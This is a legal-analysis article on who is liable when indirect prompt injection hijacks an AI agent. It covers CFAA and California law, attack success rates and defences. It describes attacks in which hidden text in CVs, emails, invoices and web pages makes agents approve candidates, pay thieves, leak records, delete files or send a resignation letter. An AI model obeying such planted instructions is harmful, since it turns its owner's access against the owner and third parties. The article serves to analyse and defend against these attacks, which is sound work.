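# Who is liable when outside data manipulates an AI agent into causing harm

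## How planted text takes over an AI agent, and who is involved

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps, acting through tools such as email, a browser or a payment system. It has to read material that strangers wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages and attachments. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in that material so that the agent follows them instead of its user's wishes. An agent hijacked this way can use the access its owner gave it to send money, hand over private records or delete files, even if the attacker never touches the owner's computers.

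Whoever suffers the loss may then want another person or company to pay for it. The attacker is the obvious candidate, but the companies that supplied the model and built the agent could also be liable, as could the business or person who deployed it. Much of the law that would decide who pays developed around human intruders and ordinary machines. How well it applies to an AI agent depends on what happens inside the agent.

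### How an agent works

At the centre of an agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a likely next one, adds that to the run and repeats. On its own a model only outputs text. Other software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop:

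1. The software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. This contains standing instructions from the agent's builder, a description of the available tools and the user's request, for example to deal with today's invoices.
2. The model outputs text. If the text has the form of a tool command, such as a command to open the newest email, the software carries it out.
3. The software adds the result, here the contents of the email, to the end of the prompt.
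4. The model processes the longer prompt and outputs another command or, once the job is finished, a closing message to the user.

The problem arises at step 3, when the email joins the same stream of tokens as the builder's instructions and the user's request. Developers usually put markers around each part, and the companies that train models teach them to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are themselves text, and training produces only a tendency, which well-chosen text can overcome. Nothing in the mechanism stops the model from treating a sentence in the email as an order. The order can also be hidden in text that the agent processes but a person reading the same page would never see.

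In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model follows that line as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

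The post's title refers to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly written website inserts it into a command that the database then runs. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot run the data as a command. David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a database handles commands and data differently while a language model only predicts the next token. Existing defences try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. Whether the law should treat the two attacks alike is a separate question that depends on what counts as unauthorised access.

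David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher ones. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable", so the people who build around it can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage.

### Attacks that look similar

In a jailbreak, the user knowingly manipulates the model, typically to get an answer that its maker trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party manipulates the model, and the user is usually a victim, or at least a bystander.

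Training data poisoning happens earlier than indirect prompt injection. The attacker slips material into the text from which a model learns, and the resulting flaw reaches everyone who uses the finished model. Indirect prompt injection leaves the model itself unchanged, so the same model goes back to doing what its user asked once the planted text is removed from the prompt.

A third related kind of attack alters physical objects. Stickers on a stop sign, for example, might make a car's camera system classify it as a speed limit sign. This attack causes a mistake of perception without giving the system any instruction. The distinction can be less clear with newer models, many of which process images as well as text. If someone wrote a command on a sign and a robot's model followed it, that would be an indirect prompt injection delivered through a camera.

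### Attacks found in the wild

Until recently, most known examples of planted instructions came from researchers. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for them on the public web. Its team searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for typical phrases. The team then had an AI model judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Filtering was necessary because most hits were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

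Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an order to change conversational tone. Others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or leave the site alone. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several contained commands to delete all files on the user's machine, though Google thought these crude versions were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the rise may be from a very low base. The archive also leaves out most social media and cannot show what attackers send by email.

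Security companies have also found planted instructions on live websites. Forcepoint found them through its own monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes similar attacks. By July, Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). These companies sell protection against such attacks, and a count of web pages with planted instructions doesn't show how many agents obeyed them.

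### How often attacks succeed

The best evidence comes from controlled tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page, in a simulated task. The tasks covered office tools, programming and the use of a computer screen, and some involved finance or home automation. One published attack was an instruction to open a garage door.

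In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between capability and safety was weak and not statistically significant.

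Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound, not an estimate of real attack frequency, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess. They also point out that an agent may process thousands of outside items a day, so even a low rate can produce many successful attacks. The attacks also had to be concealed from the user, who has little reason to look for a problem after getting a normal-looking summary.

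Newer models do better on this kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results on a later benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan picked because they tended to work on more than one model. The harms include leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases on a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Among models from other companies, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference to the risk, at least against existing attacks.

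Results are much worse against an attacker that adapts. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacking tool from Gray Swan that improves through practice. The newest version practised on the same 40 programming scenarios it was then tested on, with 200 tries at each. The table gives its results against Fable 5.1, with and without the extra detectors Anthropic uses to inspect incoming content.

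| Fable 5.1 against the stronger Shade attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Without detectors | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| With detectors | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target or to try 200 times unnoticed. Anthropic's safety filters redirected about 64% of the requests in this test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and without the detectors every successful attack came through that older model. A business that buys one model may therefore be exposed to the weaknesses of another.

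In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none succeeded in 110 scenarios. However, those attacks were developed against an earlier model, so this result is weaker evidence about attacks developed against the current one.

Good scores on older tests are therefore weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its own models, and notes that its latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests. Harder tests still find failures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has achieved this, but it is a security vendor with an interest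 in the result.

### What defences can and cannot do

The companies that sell agents do not promise a complete fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) discusses a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The post compares prompt injection to scams that target people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's own automated attacker found an attack that begins with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against this type of attack. Gavish (2026) of Google, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that a company cannot solve this problem once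 and move on.

Some defences lower the success rate of attacks by detecting suspicious text, marking outside content or training the model to ignore orders inside it. Others limit what a hijacked agent can do, and David C puts more weight on these. He advises assuming the worst case, that the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has, and building in limits that do not depend on the model. For example, a payment system can refuse any new bank account until a person has phoned the supplier, whatever the model outputs. He writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

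Users can reduce the risk too. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, to check purchases and emails before confirming them, and to give narrow instructions. A broad request to review all emails and do whatever is needed makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent. The standard of reasonable care determines how much of this the law requires, and from whom.

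### The parties

The attacker writes the planted text or arranges for an agent to find it. Attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, which is a major reason victims seek compensation from the other parties involved.

The model vendor trains and supplies the underlying AI model. It can make the model harder to manipulate, but may know little about the tools other companies connect to it. The integrator builds the agent by giving a model tools, data and permissions. It decides, for example, whether the agent can make a payment without a person's approval. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work and chooses which accounts and files it can access. The user gives the agent its task. In a company, the deployer is the employer and the user is often an employee.

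An injured third party is anyone else who suffers harm, such as a customer whose records leak. This person may have no contract with any of the others and may not know the agent exists.

One company or person can hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both the model vendor and the integrator for the Atlas agent, and a consumer who sets up an agent at home is both the deployer and the user.

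### Criminal and civil liability

Criminal liability means that the state punishes someone for an offence, for instance with a fine or prison. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious offences it usually must also prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent. Civil liability means that one party must answer to another, most often by paying compensation, and the claimant generally needs to show only that its version is more likely than not. The same act can lead to both. Within civil law, negligence is liability for foreseeable harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so even a very careful manufacturer may have to pay if its product was defective and hurt someone. This difference matters for hijacked agents because a company may be able to show that it took every known precaution and the attack still worked.

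### Two invented cases

Two cases, both invented, make it possible to compare the rules on the same facts.

In the invoice case, a firm uses an agent to handle its accounts. The agent reads incoming invoices, pays them, and has access to the customer records and the ledgers. A thief emails an invoice that contains hidden text. The thief has no password and never logs in to any of the firm's systems. When the agent processes the invoice, it follows the hidden text and does three things:

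| What the agent does | Resulting loss |
|---|---|
| Pays the thief | $48,000 |
| Sends out the records of 3,000 customers | $240,000 in response costs |
| Deletes ledgers | $12,000 in restoration costs |
| Total | $300,000 |

The stolen money is less than a sixth of the total loss. Most of the loss is the cost of responding to the leak, at $80 per customer. A rule that deals only with the stolen money would therefore leave the firm to bear most of the loss. The customers are injured third parties and may have claims of their own.

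In the household case, a consumer has an agent that controls the heating and can manage the family's stored photographs. While doing a task for the consumer, it follows instructions hidden in a web page. It overheats the heating system, which burns a resident, and erases the family's private photographs. Bodily injury is a very serious harm under the law of most countries. The photographs may be irreplaceable to the family but have almost no market price.

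## Whether planting text counts as unauthorised access under US law

The thief in the invoice case never logs in to the firm's systems, but the best-known offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking statute, require access to a computer. Prosecutors can bring charges under the CFAA, and victims can sue for compensation. No reported American decision appears to settle whether planting text for someone else's AI agent counts as accessing the computer the agent uses.

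### What the statute requires

Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and thereby obtains information. The information must come from a "protected computer", which includes any computer connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

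Section 1030(a)(4) has the same access requirement, but the person must also act knowingly and with intent to defraud, and the access must further the fraud and bring in something of value. In the invoice case, a prosecutor could easily prove intent to defraud, since the thief receives $48,000. The prosecutor would still have to prove unauthorised access, so the stolen payment raises the same problem as the leaked records.

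The case against the thief therefore needs three premises:

1. The thief accessed one of the firm's computers.
2. The thief had no authorisation for that access, or went beyond it.
3. The thief thereby obtained information.

If the agent emails the customer records to the thief, the thief has obtained information. Courts read this element broadly, and merely viewing data is probably enough, according to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024). The paper adds that access is intentional if it was the person's conscious objective, even if they meant no harm. The main dispute is over access and authorisation.

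### The gates test

The leading case on authorisation is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, searched a law enforcement database for a licence plate in return for money. He logged in with valid credentials, but his department allowed officers to use the database only for police work. Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether using valid access for an improper purpose was a crime. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, counted four that treated it as one and three that did not.

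The Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. Under the CFAA, people exceed their authorised access if they use that access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Much of the dispute was about the word "so". The government took it to mean "in those circumstances", which would have made the purpose of the search relevant. The majority thought it referred back to the use of a computer, and asked only whether Van Buren had any right to get the information that way. In the Court's example, cited by the Congressional Research Service, an employee who may open Folder Y does not break the law by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but does if they get into Folder X, which is closed to them.

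The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads the decision as making the CFAA a trespass statute, in which the basic wrong is bypassing a closed gate. The Court did not fully define a gate. One footnote suggests an authentication test, such as a password check, but another leaves open whether a contract or written policy can also close a gate. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to take a code-based approach, favours authentication. He distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps", and thinks the line between them depends partly on shared views about what invades another person's private space.

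### The case for liability

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that some prompt injection is already hacking under this test. He treats an AI system's restrictions on its output as code that closes a gate, so a user who deliberately words a prompt to get past them has gone through the gate without authorisation. The model's answer then counts as information obtained, even though the model generated it on the spot. His law review article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), develops the argument and proposes ways to limit prosecution to the more harmful cases.

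Kilovaty writes mainly about users who manipulate a model directly, for example to get bomb-making instructions or malicious code. Even there, his view is contested. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to describe such prompting as hacking, because the user doesn't spoof a password or bypass an actual code restriction. Kilovaty accepts that Kerr's distinction between barriers and speed bumps is difficult to apply to AI. A barrier doesn't have to be perfect, since people sometimes guess passwords too, but a model's refusals are largely trained tendencies, and a court might hesitate to treat those as a barrier.

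The invoice case avoids part of this difficulty. If the firm keeps its customer records behind a login and the thief has no account, the gate is closed to the thief under any definition. It is harder to show that the thief went through the gate.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Kilovaty finds it easier to make his case by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He argues that both attacks make a system do something its code would normally prevent. Kerr has described SQL injection as "unauthorized and illegal". His reasons, quoted in Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026), are that it runs contrary to the intended function of a web browser and violates norms about the proper ways to get information from a server.

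Unlike a database, a language model has no way to keep commands apart from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this to the old telephone network, which carried callers' voices and its own control signals on the same lines. A defendant could argue that planting text is not unauthorised access, because without a boundary between commands and data there is no gate to bypass.

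This objection is weaker than it looks, because a website vulnerable to SQL injection also fails to keep commands apart from data, and that failure does not make the attack lawful. Kerr's reasons concern what people understand a web form to be for. People likewise understand that an invoice is a request for payment, and that sending one gives the supplier no right to direct the customer's database. Hiding the text from human readers is good evidence that the sender knew this. The norms are less clear for web pages, because some site owners openly address AI agents, for instance to ask them to stay away. Treating every line addressed to an agent as a trespass would go too far.

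The more serious difference is which side makes the connection. In an ordinary SQL injection, the attacker sends a request to the victim's server and the server sends data back, so the attacker has clearly accessed the server. Direct prompt injection works the same way. In an indirect injection through a web page, the victim's agent visits the attacker's page. The closest equivalent is stored SQL injection, in which the attacker leaves a fragment of code that the victim's program later builds into a command. Even then, the attacker has usually placed the fragment in the victim's database.

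An emailed invoice reaches the firm's mail server, but anyone can send email there. Albert and colleagues discuss *Pulte Homes*, in which a union flooded a company with emails and phone calls. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims that depended on unauthorised access, because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked authorisation to email it. The comparison with SQL injection therefore supports much more strongly the claim that the thief had no authorisation to take the records than the claim that the thief accessed them.

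### The case against liability

Khanna argues that an attacker who plants text never crosses an access barrier. The instructions sit in the attacker's own content, which the agent has permission to read. The agent then uses its own valid credentials to reach the firm's data. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack succeeds without anyone exceeding their authorised access.

The firm cannot establish unauthorised access by arguing that the agent used the records for a purpose the firm never approved. Under *Van Buren*, purpose is irrelevant for someone who already has access. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who is allowed to open business records for billing but sells them to a competitor. That employee does not violate the CFAA, although other laws may apply. A hijacked agent is in a similar position, except that it has no improper motive of its own.

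Albert and colleagues find support for two readings in the Supreme Court's opinion. Some passages describe a person "entering" a part of the computer that is closed to them. On that reading, someone who tricks a model into revealing secrets resembles a thief who stands outside a closed door and fools the occupant into revealing them. Other passages refer to obtaining information from areas that are off limits, and do not clearly require the person to enter. The thief in the invoice case would face a much greater risk of liability on this second reading.

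They analyse four kinds of injection and reach a different answer for each. The table gives only their conclusions under section 1030(a)(2). Their analysis of damage to computers falls under section 1030(a)(5), which has separate rules on harmful transmissions.

| Kind of injection | Liability under section 1030(a)(2), according to Albert and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Direct, to retrieve information | Almost certain if the attacker has no right to use the system. Plausible but unsettled if the attacker is an ordinary user |
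| Indirect, to retrieve information | Less likely, because an innocent third party does the accessing, and does so unintentionally |
| Direct, to alter or harm the system | Possible but unclear, and only if the attacker also obtains information |
| Indirect, to alter or harm the system | Uncertain, and may depend on a novel theory that the innocent user is the attacker's tool |

They think there is a reasonable but not definitive case that both direct and indirect injections violate the CFAA, which is more favourable to liability than the table might suggest. Much of their doubt about indirect injection comes from treating the innocent user as the person who accesses the computer, which is also the weak point in Khanna's argument. Few lawyers would say that a thief accessed a computer by phoning a bookkeeper and talking them into emailing the customer list, but nearly all would say so if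 the thief sent a virus that copied the list. An agent resembles both the bookkeeper, because it responds to ordinary language, and the virus, because it is software.

### Treating the agent as the attacker's instrument

Albert and colleagues raise the tool theory mainly for poisoned training data, where the attacker knows that a model will learn from the corrupted material. They call the theory novel and doubt whether a court would accept it. But federal criminal law has a general provision for people who act through others, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b). Under it, a person who wilfully causes an act is punishable as a principal if that act would be a federal offence when "directly performed by him or another".

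This provision fits the invoice case quite well. By planting the text, the thief wilfully caused the agent to retrieve the customer records and send them out. If the thief had done this directly, without an account, it would have been access without authorisation. The agent's own permission matters less, because the court must imagine the thief in the agent's place.

Section 2(b) also avoids a problem with aiding and abetting, the more familiar form of indirect guilt. According to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), aiding and abetting requires that somebody committed the underlying offence. Nobody at the firm did, but section 2(b) applies even if the intermediary is innocent. Its wording refers to causing an act and does not require the intermediary to be a person.

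A defence lawyer would argue that the firm's own software made an authorised search, so the thief caused something lawful. This reading seems weaker because it ignores the words "directly performed by him", but courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The defence could also rely on the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that sending instructions to a shopping agent is not by itself access to the shop's servers. However, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes that ruling as preliminary and fact-specific.

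The shopping case also differs because the users had their own accounts and had asked for the help. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. An agent carrying out its user's task would normally inherit the user's right of access. Wu is concerned with companies that supply agents, but the same test would count against the thief. While the agent follows the hidden text, it is carrying out the thief's task, and the thief has no right of access for it to inherit.

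Section 2(b) is less useful to a firm that wants compensation, because it is a criminal provision and the CFAA allows civil suits against "the violator". In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a securities case, the Supreme Court refused to assume that victims can sue everyone who could be prosecuted for aiding an offence. A court could decide that causing an offence is different from aiding one, but the firm would be safer arguing that the thief personally accessed its computer through the agent.

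### California's broader wording

The same argument is easier to make under section 502 of California's Penal Code, which Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, describes as the state's equivalent of the CFAA. Section 502 covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. It defines access to include instructing a computer or causing output from it, as well as gaining entry. Under another provision, a person who causes, by any means, access to a computer in another jurisdiction counts as having personally accessed it there.

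These words come close to describing an indirect prompt injection. The thief uses the invoice to instruct the firm's system and causes it to output the records. The firm did not permit either act. Section 502 also makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer and, without permission, take or use data. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that even someone who logs in with a valid password can commit this offence, because it focuses on the unauthorised taking or use.

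Courts have not always given the broader wording its full effect. Albert and colleagues cite commentary that a section 502 claim requires substantively the same showing as a CFAA claim, so the gates test could apply to section 502 as well. In *Oracle v. Rimini*, which Wu discusses, the Ninth Circuit found no violation when Rimini, a support company, downloaded files in a way that the website's terms prohibited. But Rimini was working for customers who had a right to the files, whereas the thief has no right to obtain the firm's records by any method.

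Khanna would close the federal gap by expanding the definition of exceeding authorised access to include cases in which someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. But this definition still describes what the agent does, and leaves open whether the thief is the one who exceeds the access. Adding California's phrase about causing access would cover the thief more directly.

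### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A lawsuit in the federal court for Massachusetts could have tested some of these arguments. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in February 2025. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie registered with a Florida medical professional's identification number and then tried to extract the service's system prompt, its developer's standing instructions. One message read "Haha pwned!!", gamers' slang for having beaten someone, and others put the request next to a question about a drug's side effects.

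The complaint has five counts:

- misappropriation of trade secrets
- violation of the CFAA
- breach of contract
- circumvention of copyright protections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act
- unfair competition under Massachusetts law

The CFAA count relies on the false registration as well as the prompts. A ruling for OpenEvidence might therefore have depended on the borrowed identification number, without deciding whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access.

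Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that the CFAA does not apply to a website open to the public, and that a single 15-minute chat produced nothing confidential. Pathway also argues that OpenEvidence suffered no technological harm, such as corrupted files, and that the cost of blocking a competitor's accounts does not count as such harm. On the separate copyright claim, Pathway cites a 2024 US Copyright Office report, which it describes as concluding that adversarial prompts are not circumvention because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

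The court never decided the motion. OpenEvidence voluntarily dropped the suit in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, had bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in that case. The dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again. OpenEvidence also settled with a third company, Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

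In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claim and relied on claims of unauthorised access and business torts, according to Bush and Gray in *Prompt Injection Hacking*. By mid-2026 that case was on hold for mediation. All these disputes concern people who allegedly typed prompts into a competitor's product, so even a final judgment would leave open how the law treats an attacker who only leaves text for an agent to find.

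### The leaked records

The thief in the invoice case could not use Pathway's best defences, because the firm's customer database is not a public website and the thief did obtain the records. A prosecutor would have a good argument under section 1030(a)(2) combined with section 2(b), but a court would have to apply both to new facts. A charge under section 1030(a)(2) alone is riskier, because the thief can argue that only the agent accessed the database. The firm has a clearer claim if it can sue under California law.

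To bring a civil claim under the CFAA, the firm usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000. The statute defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and restoring data, so the $12,000 spent restoring the ledgers should qualify. But most of the firm's loss is the $240,000 it spent responding to the leak. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described loss as focused on technological harm, so a defendant would argue that the cost of investigating the system counts but the cost of notifying and helping customers does not. Albert and colleagues, however, suggest that payments to people whose data leaked could count as loss under a neighbouring part of the statute.

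The household case fits sections 1030(a)(2) and 1030(a)(4) badly, even if planting the text counts as access. Section 1030(a)(2) requires the attacker to obtain information, and section 1030(a)(4) requires a fraud. The attacker makes the agent overheat the heating system and erase photographs, but obtains no information and nothing of value. California's offence of causing a computer to be accessed has neither requirement, so it could apply.

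### The risk to security researchers

Any theory broad enough to cover a thief who plants text may also cover people who test agents for weaknesses. Albert and colleagues point out that good intentions are not a defence under section 1030(a)(2), because the required intent concerns access, not harm. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. But the policy does not stop companies from suing, and the department can change it. In defending a copyright suit, OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

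Twenty-three experts called in March 2024 for legal and technical safeguards to protect people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 others later signed a letter in support. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still described the CFAA's application to attacks on AI as a significant open question.

Before *Van Buren*, Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that merely tricking a model with queries bypasses no access barrier, and that a narrow statute would improve security. *Van Buren* removed much of the risk that someone could be liable just for breaking a website's terms of service. The decision offers less assurance to someone who extracts confidential information through a prompt, because that information may be off limits.

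Researchers can avoid most of the risk by testing their own agents or by getting the owner's consent, as in the Gray Swan competition. Publishing a live test page is riskier, because strangers' agents may read it. Khanna's article opens with a line telling AI readers to find it extremely insightful. That is hardly a crime under section 1030(a)(2), since Khanna obtains no information from anyone's computer. California's offence does not require obtaining information, so a researcher there would have to rely on the words "knowingly and without permission", or on a prosecutor choosing not to bring charges.

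## Whether planted text is a harmful transmission under US law

The CFAA also makes it an offence to send something harmful, such as a virus, to a computer, even if the attacker never accesses anything. This offence fits part of the invoice case better than the access offences do. No reported American decision appears to apply it to text planted for an AI agent, so the argument for applying it depends on the statute's wording and on rulings about older attacks.

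### The offence

Under section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person must knowingly cause "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command". As a result, the person must intentionally cause damage without authorisation to a protected computer. In the invoice case, a prosecutor would therefore have to prove four things:

1. The thief knowingly caused a transmission of one of the listed kinds.
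2. The transmission resulted in damage to one of the firm's computers.
3. The thief intended that damage.
4. The thief had no authorisation to cause it.

Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage, and section 1030(a)(5)(C) covers damage even if the person did not intend it. Both require the person to have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not, and the contrast suggests that Congress omitted the requirement on purpose.

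In section 1030(a)(5)(A), "without authorization" describes the damage, whereas in the access offences it describes the access. The agent's permission to open the ledgers therefore matters much less, because the firm never allowed the thief to destroy them.

### Sending the text

Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts as a program, information, code or command. But the four words are alternatives, and a sentence in an email is information even if it is not a command. A defendant could reply that the other three words all refer to things that operate a computer, so "information" should too. The hidden text would probably qualify even under this reading, since the thief wrote it to operate the agent.

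Courts have applied the provision to varied signals. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) discusses *United States v. Mitra*, in which a man used a radio signal to jam a police and emergency dispatch system. It also cites *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, in which the court did not require the transmitted information to be malicious.

A thief who emails an invoice clearly causes a transmission to the firm. A web page is a harder case, because the attacker's server sends the page only after the agent requests it. A defendant could argue that the agent's owner caused that transmission. But websites that infect visitors with malware also send the page only after a browser requests it, and it would be odd to say their operators transmit nothing. The statute does not require the attacker to start the exchange, and someone who writes a page for agents to read expects agents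 to load it.

### The agent's choice

Khanna also argues that whether the attacker knowingly caused a transmission depends on a causal chain that includes the agent's own decisions. But the transmission is complete once the text reaches the agent, before the agent acts on it. The agent's decisions matter to the next element, whether the damage resulted from the transmission.

A human decision does not always break the chain of causation. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Umeti* (2026), fraudsters sent companies emails that seemed to come from their suppliers, with attachments that downloaded malware when opened. A jury convicted Ebuka Umeti under section 1030(a)(5)(A), even though the attack depended on an employee choosing to open the file. Umeti did not contest causation on appeal, so the case illustrates the point without deciding it. Still, it would be strange if an agent's response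 protected the attacker when an employee's mistake did not, especially since the attacker wrote the text to produce that response.

A defendant might cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Cooley, the court treated the user who gave the agent its task as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The defendant could argue by analogy that the firm deleted its own ledgers, but the firm never asked its agent to delete them.

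Agents also ignore most planted text, as the Gray Swan competition showed, but this does not help an attacker whose text works. Section 1030(b) covers attempts as well.

The thief must also have intended the damage. In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), the Sixth Circuit interpreted this as a conscious purpose of causing damage, which does not require perfect knowledge of the consequences. A hidden instruction to delete the ledgers is strong evidence of such a purpose. The case would be much weaker if the thief asked only for a payment and the agent, while making it, deleted files without being told to. Recklessness is not enough under section 1030(a)(5)(A), and a prosecutor who relied on section 1030(a)(5)(B) instead would again have to prove unauthorised access.

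### Whether a wrong decision is damage

The statute defines damage as an "impairment to the integrity or availability" of a computer system or program, or of the information stored there. *Pulte Homes* gives one of the fuller explanations of these words. After Pulte fired a construction worker, a union hired an automatic dialling service and encouraged its members to email three executives. Thousands of calls and emails followed, which kept customers from getting through to sales offices and overfilled inboxes so that employees could not use their business email.

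The Sixth Circuit rejected Pulte's access claims but allowed its transmission claim to proceed. Nobody disputed that calls and emails were transmissions, so the court assumed this. It took the ordinary meaning of "integrity" to include soundness and an uncorrupted condition. On this view, a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use data or a system. The court contrasted Pulte's claim with an earlier case about unwanted text messages, which failed because the plaintiff had not claimed that the messages stopped her from receiving or sending anything.

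A prosecutor could argue that a hijacked agent is no longer sound, since it follows the thief's instructions while the planted text remains in its prompt. *United States v. Yucel* (2015) gives this argument some support. A federal trial court in New York refused to dismiss a section 1030(a)(5)(A) charge against an alleged founder of the organisation behind Blackshades, malware that let users control victims' computers remotely. Yücel had argued that the provision was too vague to apply to him. But remote-control malware adds software to the victim's machine, while indirect prompt injection usually leaves the model and the surrounding software unchanged.

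The contrary argument is that the agent is working as built and has made a bad decision because of bad input. If every such decision were damage, a sender might commit a computer crime whenever an ordinary false invoice fooled a firm's accounting software. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask when a machine learning system counts as damaged, and leave the question open. They suggest that the provision might cover someone who alters images of cheques so that a bank's software misreads the amounts. However, they count the bank's lost money as the damage, while the statute defines damage in terms of data and systems.

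The narrower view seems better. A wrong decision is probably not damage by itself, but it causes damage if the agent then deletes data, corrupts it or stops a system from working. The case for liability is stronger for poisoned training data than for a misleading prompt, because poisoned data changes the model itself.

### Altered road signs and other physical objects

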